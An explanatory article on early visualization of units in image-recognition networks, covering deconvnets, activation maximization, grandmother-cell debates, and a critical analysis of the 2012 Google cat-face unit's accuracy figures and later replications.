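# Early visualization of units in image networks: deconvolution, top-activating patches and the 2012 cat neuron

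## What a unit in an image network is, and how to ask what it responds to

Feature visualization is the practice of making pictures that show what the parts of a neural network respond to. An image-recognition network takes in the pixels of a picture and outputs, for instance, a probability for each of a thousand kinds of object. It computes this output using many simple elements called units, each of which turns the numbers it receives into one number, its activation. Training adjusts the weights with which units combine their inputs until the network's outputs are right. No programmer decides what a given unit should respond to, so researchers have to find out after training what the units between input and output do.

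Between 2012 and 2014, several groups produced the first convincing pictures of what units in image networks respond to. Some units deep inside the networks seemed to respond to things that have names, such as faces, text or dogs, and the pictures encouraged the idea that a network recognizes a cat by using a unit that detects cats. How well the pictures support that idea depends on how the researchers made them and on what a unit must do to count as a cat detector.

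### Inside a convolutional network

Most of these networks are convolutional networks. Zeiler and Fergus (2013) describe a typical one in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*. They trained it on 1.3 million labelled photographs from ImageNet. The network's input is an image of 224 by 224 pixels, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue.

The first layer has 96 filters. A filter is a small grid of learned weights, here 7 by 7 pixels and three colours deep. The network lays the filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it and adds up the products. Then it moves the filter two pixels along and repeats this until it has covered the image. The sums form a grid called a feature map. If a filter's weights run from negative on the left to positive on the right, its feature map has high values wherever the image goes from dark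 to bright, so the filter works as an edge detector. Because the weights are the same at every position, "unit" in a convolutional layer usually means a filter together with all the places where the network applies it.

Rectification, max(x, 0), then replaces every negative value with zero. Max pooling keeps only the largest value in each 3-by-3 block of the feature map, so the output changes little when an edge moves by a pixel or two. A last step evens out the contrast between feature maps. The first layer outputs a stack of 96 maps, each 55 by 55, and the second layer's filters run over this stack as the first layer's filters ran over the pixels. The fifth layer outputs 256 maps of only 6 by 6. The layers after it are fully connected, meaning that every unit takes input from the whole layer below, and a final step converts the results into class probabilities.

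The part of the image that can affect a given activation is its receptive field. In the first layer this is just the 7-by-7 patch under the filter. Pooling combines three neighbouring positions in each direction, and since these lie two pixels apart, the field widens to 7 + 2 × 2 = 11 pixels. In general, a window k steps wide over inputs that lie s pixels apart adds (k − 1) × s pixels. For the network of Zeiler and Fergus the sum goes like this:

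| Stage | Window width | Distance between inputs (pixels) | Receptive field (pixels across) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Layer 1 filter | 7 | 1 | 7 |
| Layer 1 pooling | 3 | 2 | 11 |
| Layer 2 filter | 5 | 4 | 27 |
| Layer 2 pooling | 3 | 8 | 43 |
| Layer 3 filter | 3 | 16 | 75 |
| Layer 4 filter | 3 | 16 | 107 |
| Layer 5 filter | 3 | 16 | 139 |

A patch 7 pixels across has room for an edge or a spot of colour, while one 139 pixels across covers more than a third of the image's area and can hold a whole dog's head. A fifth-layer unit could therefore respond to a dog's head, but it takes an experiment to find out whether it does.

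First-layer filters need no special visualization method. Their weights apply directly to red, green and blue pixel values, so each filter can be printed as a small colour picture. This picture also shows the pattern that the unit responds to most strongly. Before rectification, the unit computes a weighted sum of its input, so among all patches of equal overall strength, the one proportional to the filter gives the highest result.

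Neither point holds in higher layers. A second-layer filter has weights for 96 feature maps instead of three colours, and there is no natural way to display them as an image. Some researchers blended the first-layer filters in proportion to the second-layer weights, but this ignores rectification and pooling. Pooling gives the same output whether an edge is at the left or right of a block. Many different arrangements of pixels can therefore produce the same activation in a deep unit, and their number tends to grow with every layer.

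### Three ways of asking

The simplest approach is to run a large collection of images through the network and keep those that activate the unit most, called its top-activating examples. These are real photographs that a person can take in at a glance. But Erhan, Bengio and colleagues pointed out in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009) that someone still has to decide how many examples to keep and what they have in common. Often only part of each image matters to the unit, and it is hard to tell which part by looking. For example, if the top nine images all show dogs on lawns, the unit could be responding to the dogs or to the grass.

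Another approach drops the collection and computes an artificial image, the optimal stimulus, that drives the unit as high as possible. In symbols, one looks for

x* = arg max h(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ,

where h(x) is the unit's activation for image x, and the condition fixes the overall strength of the image at ρ, since otherwise one could often raise the activation simply by turning up the contrast. Erhan and colleagues introduced this technique for deep networks under the name "activation maximization": start from random noise, work out which small change to the pixels would raise the activation most, make that change, and repeat until the activation stops rising. In networks that they had trained on small images of digits and on 12-by-12 patches of photographs, most random starting points led to roughly the same picture for a given unit, which surprised them. With patches of 20 by 20 pixels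 this agreement broke down.

That failure matters because the networks of 2012 and after worked on images at least 200 pixels on a side. This kind of search can stop at an image that is better only than similar images. Zeiler and Fergus also objected that the method needs a carefully chosen starting point, and that a single best image doesn't show how far the input can vary before the unit stops responding. For example, one optimal image of a dog's face won't show that a unit responds to dogs' faces from every angle.

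The remaining approach starts with a real image and one activation it caused, and projects that activation back through the layers to the pixels. The result is a picture of the structures in the image that contributed to the response. Zeiler and Fergus did this with a backward network called a deconvnet. Unlike a list of top examples, a projection can narrow down which part of an image mattered, but it covers only one response to one image at a time.

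### Grandmother cells and distributed codes

For decades, neuroscientists had been asking what single cells respond to, and the network researchers knew this. Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2012) trained the Google network with the cat-face unit. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, they wrote that the conjecture that the human brain contains "grandmother neurons" had inspired their approach.

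Gross (2002), in *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"*, traces the name "grandmother cell" to a humorous story that Jerry Lettvin told his students at MIT around 1969. In the story, a neurosurgeon finds about 18,000 neurons that respond only to a person's mother, however she appears. He removes them from a patient, who afterwards remembers eating blintzes but not who cooked them. The surgeon then moves on to grandmother cells. The Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski had seriously proposed much the same idea in 1967. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had found that cells at successive stages of the visual system respond to increasingly specific patterns, and Konorski supposed that this progression ends in single neurons for faces, hands or places.

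The rival view is that the brain uses a distributed code, in which it takes many cells together to represent a concept. In Gross's illustration, one cell responds to wrinkles, another to white hair, and another to several different old women, and only the pattern across all of them identifies a particular grandmother.

Horace Barlow's "neuron doctrine" of 1972 lies between these positions, though nearer the first. Barlow held that at the higher levels of the visual system only a small proportion of neurons are active at any moment, and that each active neuron carries a great deal of information. He thought it would take a handful of cells to represent everything in a percept. He called them "cardinal" cells, because there are more cardinals than popes, in answer to William James's older idea of a single "pontifical" cell.

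For a long time the best evidence for grandmother cells came from monkeys. In the early 1970s Gross and colleagues reported neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system, that fired selectively to hands and faces. But according to Gross, even the most selective face cells usually fire to a variety of other faces, though more weakly. Members of an ensemble would behave this way, whereas a grandmother cell, which detects one individual, should be more selective.

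*Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues, 2005) then reported recordings from eight epilepsy patients with electrodes in the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory. One neuron responded to all seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston on her own and to almost nothing else among 87 pictures. Another responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her and her written name, which shares no visual features with the pictures. Of 993 recorded "units" (in this field, a single neuron or a few whose signals cannot be separated), only 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 of those responded consistently to different views of the same person, building, animal or object.

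These became the most famous candidates for grandmother cells, but the researchers who found them declined to call them that. Some of the cells responded to more than one person, and a session of about half an hour can test only a tiny fraction of what a patient can recognize. The cells were also easy to find, which counts against the idea, because an experimenter with around 90 pictures would be extremely lucky to include the one thing a neuron responded to.

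In 2006 Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues quantified that last argument in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*. They estimated, from how often recorded neurons responded, that a neuron in this region responds to about 0.54% of the things a person knows. If an adult recognizes between 10,000 and 30,000 objects, each neuron responds to some 50 to 150 of them, and a typical picture activates about 5 million neurons. They regarded 0.54% as an upper bound, because electrodes tend to miss cells that stay silent. But even if the true figure were several times smaller, each neuron would respond to more than one object.

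The argument continues, partly because "grandmother cell" has more than one meaning. Barwich (2019), in *The Value of Failure in Science*, notes that some writers meant a cell for one particular grandmother and others a cell for grandmothers in general. Barwich considers the idea a failure, superseded by sparse coding, in which a small group of active cells represents each thing. A published commentary on the article replies that the person-specific cells simply are grandmother cells. The general meaning is the relevant one for image networks, because the candidates are units for cats or faces as a class. Researchers studying these networks also have no half-hour limit, so they can run every image in a collection through the network and record every response.

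### Precision and recall

Top-activating examples show only the extreme end of a unit's responses. In *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*, Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014) point out that if the ten images that excite a unit most are all cats, we still don't know how it responds to other cats. They define a grandmother cell for cats as a unit that fires strongly on all cats and on nothing else. The standard measures of these two requirements are recall, the share of cats that the unit detects, and precision, the share of its detections that are cats.

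Suppose a collection of 1,000 images contains 100 cats, and we count the unit as detecting a cat whenever its activation passes a threshold. At a high threshold, only 10 images pass and all of them show cats, so precision is 100% and recall is 10%. At a lower threshold, 40 images pass and 30 show cats, so precision falls to 75% and recall rises to 30%. At a still lower threshold, 200 images pass and 80 show cats, so precision is 40% and recall is 80%. The unit's top ten images would look like proof of a cat detector, but at each of these thresholds it either misses most of the cats or raises more false alarms than correct detections.

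Precision and recall both depend on the threshold, so researchers often report average precision, which averages the precision over all levels of recall. A perfect detector scores 1. A unit whose activations are unrelated to cats would score about 0.1, the proportion of cat images in this collection.

Plain accuracy, the share of all images that the detector classifies correctly, is easier to misread. At the lowest threshold above, the unit wrongly accepts 120 images and misses 20 cats, so it is 86% accurate, while a unit that never fired would be 90% accurate.

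## The 2012 Google network whose unit responded to cat faces

In June 2012, Le and colleagues presented their network at a machine-learning conference in Edinburgh. They wanted to know whether a network could develop a face detector from unlabelled images, and they measured its units by accuracy. Researchers usually built face detectors by collecting many images labelled as containing faces, often with a box around each face. Methods for learning from unlabelled images existed, but most had so far produced only detectors for edges and blobs.

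The researchers reasoned that if a "grandmother neuron" for faces could form without labels, a baby could in principle learn to group faces just from seeing many of them, without teaching or reward. Most of the paper is about faces, and only a few paragraphs cover the cat unit, which became much more famous.

Le and colleagues suspected that earlier attempts had been too small. Researchers usually shrank their datasets and networks to keep training times reasonable, and a typical image was 32 by 32 pixels. The Google project scaled up the images, the network and the computing power together.

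### Ten million frames and a billion weights

Le and colleagues trained the network on colour images of 200 by 200 pixels, taking a single frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos to avoid duplicates. To estimate how common faces were, they ran an off-the-shelf face detector over 100,000 random patches of 60 by 60 pixels, and it marked fewer than 3% as faces. They gave no such figure for cats but noted that cats are quite common on YouTube.

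The network has nine layers, arranged in three stages that each consist of a filtering layer, a pooling layer and a contrast normalization layer.

The first-stage filters cover windows of 18 by 18 pixels. Each position has its own weights, so the Google network is not convolutional. "Unit" therefore has a narrower meaning here than in a convolutional network, and refers to one element that takes its input from one fixed part of the image. An edge detector in the top left corner can't be reused in the bottom right, where training has to produce another one.

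Le and colleagues chose this design because they considered separate weights more plausible as a model of the brain, and because separate weights let the network learn more kinds of tolerance. When a convolutional network pools neighbouring outputs of one filter, it becomes tolerant only to shifts, because those outputs respond to the same pattern at different positions. With separate weights, neighbouring units can learn to respond to slightly rotated or enlarged versions of a pattern, and pooling them also gives some tolerance to changes in rotation or size.

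The pooling layer combines neighbourhoods of 5 by 5 units. Instead of keeping the largest value, as max pooling does, it takes the square root of the sum of the squares, an operation known as L2 pooling:

p = √(h₁² + h₂² + … )

In the slides for *Tera-scale deep learning* (2012), a talk about the project, Le gave an example in which one filter detects an edge at one location and another detects the same edge at a second location. An image with the edge at the first location produces outputs of 1 and 0, which pool to √(1² + 0²) = 1. If the edge moves to the second location, the outputs are 0 and 1, and the pooled value is still 1.

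Contrast normalization then subtracts a weighted average of the neighbouring values from each value and divides the result by a measure of how large those neighbours are, so faint and strong patterns end up with similar values. Because of the subtraction, activations can be negative, unlike the rectified activations in Zeiler and Fergus's network.

The network had about a billion adjustable weights, while other large networks of the time had around 10 million. Le and colleagues pointed out that the human visual cortex still has about a million times as many neurons and synapses. Training took three days on 1,000 machines with a total of 16,000 processor cores. Each copy of the network took up 169 machines, and five copies trained at the same time on different portions of the data, exchanging weight updates through central servers.

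### What training minimized

A network without labels needs some other goal. This one was an autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct its input from its own internal description of it. For each stage, training looked for weights that minimize

Σᵢ ( ‖W₂W₁ᵀx⁽ⁱ⁾ − x⁽ⁱ⁾‖² + λ Σⱼ √(ε + Hⱼ(W₁ᵀx⁽ⁱ⁾)²) ).

Here x⁽ⁱ⁾ is the i-th input, which is an image in the first stage and the output of the stage below in the others. The product W₁ᵀx⁽ⁱ⁾ is the filters' output, and W₂ turns this output back into an estimate of the input. The first term is the squared difference between the estimate and the input. It is small only if the filters preserve most of the information in the input.

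The second term penalizes activity after pooling. Hⱼ selects the filters that belong to the j-th pooling unit and gives them equal weights that stay fixed during training. Apart from the small constant ε, the square root is the output of that pooling unit. The factor λ, which Le and colleagues set to 0.1, sets the weight of the penalty relative to the reconstruction error.

This penalty favours sparse activity, in which only a few pooling units respond to any given image. It also favours placing filters that tend to be active together next to each other in the same pool, which makes the pooled unit respond to a family of related patterns. For example, if two filters both output 1 for the same image, they add √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.41 to the penalty (ignoring ε) when they belong to the same pooling unit, and 1 + 1 = 2 when they belong to different ones.

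The three stages were trained jointly on the sum of their objectives. No term in that sum refers to faces or cats, so any unit that responds to cats appears because it helps describe YouTube frames efficiently.

### Finding the best unit

Training doesn't mark any unit as the face unit, so Le and colleagues used labels to search for it. Their test set of 37,000 images contained 13,026 faces from the Labeled Faces in the Wild collection, and the rest were random images from ImageNet. For each unit, they placed 20 evenly spaced thresholds between its lowest and highest activation on the test set. At each threshold, they classified an image as a face if the unit's activation was higher, and they took the best of the 20 accuracies as the unit's score. The published figure is the score of the best unit.

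They repeated the test with 10,000 cat faces against 18,409 ImageNet images, and with 13,026 images of people against 23,974 others from a benchmark of black-and-white street scenes. The proportions are the same in all three tests, so a detector that labeled every image negative would be right 64.8% of the time.

| Detector | Faces | Human bodies | Cat faces |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always answering no | 64.8% | 64.8% | 64.8% |
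| Best unit with random weights | 67.0% | 66.5% | 66.0% |
| Best unit in the first layer | 71.0% | 67.2% | 67.1% |
| Best of 100,000 linear filters | 74.0% | 68.1% | 67.8% |
| Best unit without contrast normalization | 78.5% | 71.8% | 69.3% |
| Best unit in the full network | 81.7% | 76.7% | 74.8% |

(Le and colleagues also print 76.8% for bodies and 74.6% for cats. The differences are too small to matter.)

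The linear filters are a useful comparison because they involve almost no learning. Each filter is a patch from the training images, used as a template. The researchers measured how closely each test image matched it, pixel by pixel, and then tried 20 thresholds as before. For faces, the best template reached 74% accuracy, more than half of the way from always answering no to the face unit's accuracy. One reason may be that the faces came from one collection and the other images from another. If the portraits share a typical framing, a blurry oval in the right place is enough to separate many of them from ImageNet photographs. For cats, the best template covered less than a third of the gap between always answering no and the cat unit. The test may also have been unfair to the units, because random ImageNet images can contain people or cats, and a unit that correctly responded to them would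 have been marked wrong.

Le and colleagues picked the best unit and scored it on the same set of images, which inflates the score. With so many units to choose from, some will do better on a particular test set than they would on new images, and the top-scoring unit is likely to be one of them. The standard way to avoid this is to pick the unit on one set of images and score it on another.

Choosing the best of many units probably inflated its measured accuracy only slightly. When the same search was run on a network with the same architecture but random weights, the best unit reached only 66.0% for cats, 1.2 points above always answering no. On 28,409 images, the standard error of an accuracy near 75% is about a quarter of a percentage point, so by a rough calculation the highest-scoring of 100,000 equally good units would exceed its true accuracy by only about one point. The trained network's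 best cat unit was 10 points above the baseline, so most of its lead must come from training.

We can't tell from this calculation whether the same unit would score highest on a different kind of test set. In *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*, Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026) searched modern networks for units that prefer faces, bodies or scenes, using more than one standard set of images. They found very different units depending on which set they used.

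### What 74.8% accuracy means for cats

An accuracy of 74.8% on the cat test means 21,250 correct answers out of 28,409. The unit could have reached that total by finding only 2,841 of the 10,000 cats (28%) and correctly rejecting all 18,409 other images, by finding every cat and wrongly accepting 7,159 other images, or by anything in between.

| Possible behaviour at 74.8% accuracy | Cats found (recall) | Other images accepted | Precision |
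| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No false alarms | 2,841 (28%) | 0 | 100% |
| Equal error rates | 7,480 (75%) | 4,639 (25%) | 62% |
| No missed cats | 10,000 (100%) | 7,159 (39%) | 58% |

These are very different detectors. Le and colleagues published histograms of the activations for cats and for other images, but did not report precision or recall. The same arithmetic shows only that the face unit, with 81.7% accuracy, found at least 48% of the faces.

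Precision also depends on how common cats are. In this test they made up 35% of the images, far more than in most collections. Suppose that cats appear in only 3% of images and that the unit still misclassifies 25.2% of images with cats and 25.2% of those without. Out of 1,000 images, it would detect about 22 of the 30 with cats and wrongly accept about 244 of the other 970. Its precision would then be 22 out of 266, or about 8%. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms, but we can't tell from the published accuracy how many more cats the unit would miss.

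For reasons like these, *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) recommends judging single units by both their hit rate (another name for recall) and their false-alarm rate, the share of other images they accept. One way to combine them is to subtract the false-alarm rate from the hit rate, which gives 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for a useless one. This score doesn't change when cats become rarer. The three possible cat units in the table would score 0.28, 0.50 and 0.61.

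The results support the claim that the network, without any labels, developed a unit whose activation was more closely related to cat faces than that of any simple template the researchers tried. But none of the units would meet the stronger standard of a grandmother cell for cats.

### The two kinds of picture

Numbers like these didn't make the unit famous. The pictures did, and Le and colleagues made them in two ways.

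The Google researchers first showed the 48 test images that most activated the face unit. They considered this method reliable because the test set was large, but warned that top examples can reflect noise. Even if all 48 images are faces, they make up less than 0.4% of the faces in the test set, so we can't tell from them how many of the other faces the unit misses.

They then computed an optimal stimulus, using the approach of Erhan and colleagues. The formula in the paper reads

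x* = arg min f(x; W, H), subject to ‖x‖₂ = 1,

where f is the unit's output, x is the image, and W and H are the weights of the trained network. Taken literally, this describes the image that the unit responds to least. The text speaks of maximizing the output, so "arg min" must be a slip for "arg max".

The search produces a blurred cat's face for the cat unit and a blurred human face for the face unit. The calculation uses no photographs, so the face comes from the network's weights. This makes the picture better evidence than the top examples that the unit responds to the face itself rather than to something that often accompanies faces, such as a plain background. But the search can get stuck, as Le and colleagues acknowledged, and the picture doesn't show how strongly the unit responds to other things, so a unit with the 8% precision of the example above could have the same optimal stimulus.

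Gale and colleagues note that researchers have used readable images like these as evidence for grandmother cells, and that it isn't clear whether the images measure the same thing as a test of how well a unit separates one class from all others.

### Moved, turned and missing faces

A face detector should still work when the face moves or turns. Le and colleagues shifted and resized ten images of faces and plotted the face unit's average response. For rotation, they used ten sequences from another collection, in which a person's head turns away from the camera. According to Le's slides, the shifts were up to 20 pixels, the sizes ranged from 0.4 to 1.6 times the original, and the rotations were up to 90 degrees. Le and colleagues concluded that the unit was robust to all three changes.

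The result for shifts is more interesting than it would be in a convolutional network, where the design provides much of the tolerance. This network had to learn whatever tolerance pooling didn't provide. But ten faces are a small sample, and the average response can stay high even if the response to one or two of them drops sharply. The paper's conclusion also attributes these tolerances to the body and cat units, although the paper describes the tests only for the face unit.

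Le and colleagues also tested whether the face unit depended on faces in the training images. They removed every training image in which a face detector found a face, then trained the network again. The best unit's accuracy fell from 81.7% to 72.5%, slightly below that of the best linear filter. So the face unit's accuracy came partly from training on faces, not just from the architecture or from learning about images in general. Still, 72.5% is well above the random network's 67.0%. Either the face detector had missed some faces, or features learned from other objects help somewhat in recognizing faces.

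Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, later ran a more careful version of this experiment, though with a network that learned from labels. They trained one network on images without faces. After an automatic search for faces, two people checked the remaining images and removed any with a human or primate face, including cartoons. The fifth layer of a normally trained network had four filters that responded more to faces than to any of 204 kinds of object, on average 3.63 times as strongly as to the next-best category. The network trained without faces had two such filters, with a ratio of only 1.29.

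The layer as a whole lost much less. A new classifier using all the fifth layer's outputs recognized faces with 86.5% accuracy in the face-deprived network, against 93.9% in the normal one. Training on faces therefore made individual filters much more selective, but the layer carried considerable information about faces even when no single filter was especially selective for them.

### The ImageNet result

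The paper's other main result is 15.8% accuracy at sorting ImageNet photographs into 22,000 categories. Random guessing would get less than 0.005%. The best earlier result was 9.3%, so this was a relative improvement of 70%.

This result came from a different procedure than the findings about single units. Le and colleagues started with a network that had trained without labels on images from both YouTube and ImageNet. They added a classifier for each category on top and then adjusted the whole network using ImageNet's labels. The same network reached 13.6% when it started from random weights and learned only from the labels. Training without labels therefore accounts for 2.2 of the 6.5 points gained over the earlier record. It added more on an older version of ImageNet with about 10,000 categories, where the network reached 19.2% with it and 16.1% without it. The best earlier result on that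 version was 16.7%.

The classifiers used all the units in the top layer, so their success shows that the layer as a whole contained useful information. This would be compatible with a distributed code.

### Looking for such units again

In the same year, Coates, Karpathy and Ng found face units using much less computing power, as they reported in *Emergence of Object-Selective Features in Unsupervised Feature Learning*. They cut 57 million random 32-by-32-pixel patches from the preview images of 1.4 million YouTube videos. Then they applied a form of K-means, an algorithm that sorts data into groups and keeps one typical pattern for each group, and used these patterns as filters. A first round produced filters for small pieces of a patch, a pooling step combined similar filters, and a second round produced 150,000 filters for whole patches. This took three days on 240 processor cores, compared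 with the 16,000 cores Google had used.

They scored each filter as a face detector by its average precision, the area under its precision–recall curve. The best filter scored 86%. A linear classifier trained on labelled faces scored 77%, and the best filter that K-means learned directly from the pixels, without the pooling step, scored 64%.

In one respect this is stronger evidence than the Google result. The test set had tens of thousands of faces among several hundred thousand other images, so a filter unrelated to faces would score about 10%. A filter can score 86% only if its precision stays high while it finds most of the faces, which Google's accuracy of 81.7% doesn't guarantee. The random cropping also answers a possible objection to the Google experiment, that faces may have been unusually easy to learn because people who film them tend to put them in the middle of the picture. Coates,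 Karpathy and Ng estimated that far fewer than 0.1% of their patches contained a well-framed face.

Only "a handful" of the 150,000 filters were good face detectors, and the researchers reported no detectors for other object classes. The best filters responded to faces at particular positions and sizes. A pooled unit that responded to faces over a wider range of positions and sizes scored 80%.

The closest replication of the Google network is by Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013), in *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*. They mainly wanted to show that graphics processors could do the same work at a fraction of the cost. They trained a network with 1.8 billion weights on three machines, and their architecture, training images and search for the best unit were very similar to Google's. They also trained a network with 11 billion weights on 16 machines.

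| Detector | Faces | Upper bodies | Cats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always answering no | 64.7% | 64.7% | 64.7% |
| Best unit with random weights | 64.8% | 64.8% | 64.8% |
| Best unit, 1.8 billion weights | 88.2% | 80.2% | 73.0% |
| Best unit, 11 billion weights | 86.5% | 74.5% | 69.4% |

The smaller network did better than Google's on faces and bodies and slightly worse on cats, and the optimal stimuli looked similar. This time the search gained almost nothing in a random network, which is further evidence that luck contributed little to the original scores. The replication wasn't fully independent, because Andrew Ng was an author of all three papers and Quoc Le helped with this one.

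The larger network had six times as many weights, but surprisingly, its best units were less selective for all three classes. Its best cat unit had an accuracy of 69.4%, which means it could have found as few as 13% of the cats. Coates, Huval and colleagues thought that networks of this size might need new training algorithms or new methods of analysis.

Later researchers tried other ways of training without labels. *Ambient Sound Provides Supervision for Visual Learning* (Owens, Wu and colleagues, 2016) describes a convolutional network trained to predict from one frame of a video what kind of sound accompanied it. For each of the 256 filters in the top convolutional layer, the researchers collected the 60 images, out of 200,000, that activated it most, and asked people whether these images had an object in common. A filter counted as selective for an object if at least 60% of its images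 contained that object.

By this measure, 91 of the 256 filters were selective, compared with 117 in a network that had learned from scene labels. A network trained to track moving things in videos had 72, many of them for grass, ground or water, and one trained to estimate the camera's motion had 27. The training task also affected which objects the filters responded to. In the sound network, 49 filters responded to things with a characteristic sound, such as babies and waterfalls, compared with 26 in the scene network. But this method uses only the top 60 of 200,000 images, so it doesn't measure how many babies a "baby" filter misses. Owens and colleagues also cautioned that the networks with few selective filters might represent objects in a more distributed way that the method can't detect.

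In more recent studies, researchers have checked the units they found on a separate set of images, which Le and colleagues did not do. In *Self-supervised learning yields representational signatures of category-selective cortex*, Janini and Cichy (2026) examined eight networks trained on ImageNet photographs without their labels. About 3.6% of the units in the final layer they tested responded more to faces than to scenes and objects, and as a group these units kept their preference on two new image sets. To qualify, a unit needed only a statistically reliable difference in average response. This is much easier to meet than detecting most faces with few false alarms, which partly explains why so many units qualified.

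These studies also revisit the random-weight baseline, and researchers have disagreed about it. Baek, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, reported that about 0.58% of units in the fifth layer of networks with random weights were selective for faces, and that these units also preferred faces in new images. Janini and Cichy applied their own test to an untrained network and found candidate units, but the preference disappeared on new images. Dipani and Ratan Murty tested 20 untrained networks and found no selective units at a strict threshold. They found some at a looser threshold, but the units' preferences didn't consistently carry over to other images. On balance, these findings agree with the Google result, where the best random unit did only slightly better than always answering no.

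A unit could respond to faces without the network using it. Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, tested this by switching units off. They identified units that responded selectively to faces, bodies, scenes or written words in a network trained without labels, and added a classifier for the 1,000 ImageNet categories. Then they set all the face units to zero, measured how much accuracy dropped for each category, and did the same for the other groups. Removing each group lowered accuracy on different categories, and the patterns of these drops were almost uncorrelated, with an average correlation of 0.02. The classifier was therefore using the groups in distinct ways. But they removed whole groups of units across many layers, so the experiment doesn't show how much any one unit contributes.

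## How Zeiler and Fergus projected a unit's response back onto the image

The image that most strongly activated Google's cat unit was artificial. Zeiler and Fergus, at New York University, worked from real photographs instead and projected single activations back to the pixels. They adapted their tool, the deconvnet, from a method for learning from unlabelled images.

### Where the deconvnet came from

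A convolutional network computes feature maps from an image. *Deconvolutional Networks* (Zeiler, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) describes a network that works in the opposite direction and builds an image out of feature maps. Wherever a map has a non-zero value, the network places a copy of that map's filter, scaled by the value, and then it adds up all the copies. To analyse a photograph, one searches for feature maps that reproduce it with as little activity as possible. For a single layer and a greyscale photograph y, this means minimizing

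(λ/2) ‖ Σₖ zₖ ∗ fₖ − y ‖² + Σₖ |zₖ|,

where zₖ is the k-th feature map, fₖ is its filter, and ∗ (convolution) stands for placing the scaled copies and adding them up. The first term measures how far the result is from the photograph. The second adds up the absolute values in the maps, and λ sets the balance between the two.

Google's autoencoder had a similar goal, but it also had filters that computed its internal description directly from the image. A deconvolutional network has no such filters, so it must search for the best maps for each new image. Training alternates between searching for the maps with the filters fixed and adjusting the filters with the maps fixed. Zeiler and colleagues trained one three-layer network on photographs of fruit and vegetables and another on city scenes. The first layer learned edges, the second learned corners and curves, and the third learned shapes such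 as parallel lines and boxes. The researchers projected the higher layers' filters down to pixels to see what those layers had learned.

These networks had no pooling. Zeiler, Taylor and Fergus (2011) added max pooling in *Adaptive Deconvolutional Networks for Mid and High Level Feature Learning*. Max pooling discards the position of the largest value in each block, but the network needs that position to rebuild the image, so they stored it separately in what they called switches.

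With the switches, they could project a single fourth-layer activation down to pixels. For a photograph of a woman, the second-strongest activation reproduced her left eye, mouth and left shoulder but little else, while the third-strongest mainly reproduced her hair. They also printed the 25 strongest activations of selected filters side by side, similar to the display that later became famous.

They also tested how much the switches mattered. Projections that used the stored positions were sharp. When they instead spread each value evenly over its block, the pictures blurred, and when they put each value at the centre of its block, the parts of the picture no longer lined up. An object classifier that took these reconstructions as input was also less accurate.

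In *Stochastic Pooling for Regularization of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (January 2013), Zeiler and Fergus used a deconvnet to inspect small convolutional classifiers that had already been trained on labeled images. They were studying different kinds of pooling. Zeiler reports in the thesis *Hierarchical Convolutional Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2014) that, for a picture of a horse, projections from the third layer contained many of the horse's edges with max pooling but had no discernible structure with average pooling.

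Later that year they applied the same idea to their much larger ImageNet network. In this role the deconvnet runs the classifier's operations in reverse. All its weights come from the classifier, so it doesn't need any training.

### The algorithm

1. Run a photograph through the classifier and store the switches, meaning the position of the largest value in every pooling region.
2. Choose one activation and set all others in its layer to zero, including those at other positions in the same feature map.
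3. Unpool: put each value at the position stored in its switch and fill the rest of the block with zeros. (Skip this step where the classifier has no pooling.)
4. Rectify: replace negative values with zero.
5. Filter with the transposed weights, which gives a reconstruction of the layer below.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the reconstruction reaches the pixels.

"Transposed" means that the deconvnet uses each weight in the opposite direction. The classifier multiplies the values under a filter by the filter's weights and adds the products into one number. The deconvnet multiplies one number by each of the weights and adds the products to the positions that lay under the filter, which places a scaled copy of the filter there, as in the deconvolutional networks of 2010. Programs implement this as a convolution with the filter flipped vertically and horizontally.

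To see what each step contributes, suppose the classifier computed the 4-by-4 feature map on the left below and pooled it in 2-by-2 blocks. The largest values in the four blocks are 3, 4, 6 and 3, and the switches store their positions. On the way down, the layer above passes back the values 5, −1, 0 and 2, one for each block.

```
Forward map         Unpooled            Rectified

1  3 |  0  2        0  5 |  0  0        0  5 |  0  0
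0  2 |  4  1        0  0 | -1  0        0  0 |  0  0
-----+------        -----+------        -----+------
2  0 |  1  0        0  0 |  0  0        0  0 |  0  0
6  1 |  0  3        0  0 |  0  2        0  0 |  0  2
```

The deconvnet puts the 5 where the 3 was in the top left block, the −1 where the 4 was, and so on. It takes only positions from the forward map, not values. The 6 at the bottom left was the map's strongest response, but its block receives a 0 because the chosen activation doesn't depend on it. The projection therefore omits that part of the image, and it can leave out a prominent object in the same way if the object doesn't affect the unit.

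A negative value such as the −1 means the pattern at that position lowered the chosen activation. Rectification sets such values to zero, so the final picture mostly shows structures that raised the activation.

Now suppose that the filter is a small edge detector with −1 in both cells of its left column and 1 in both cells of its right column. The deconvnet places one copy multiplied by 5 and another multiplied by 2, and the result is a grid of 5 by 5:

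```
0  -5   5   0   0
0  -5   5   0   0
0   0   0   0   0
0   0   0  -2   2
0   0   0  -2   2
```

If the layer below is the image, this is the finished picture. It contains two vertical edges, each going from dark to bright, and the upper one has more contrast because it contributed more. If there are more layers below, the grid is the input to the next round of unpooling, rectifying and filtering.

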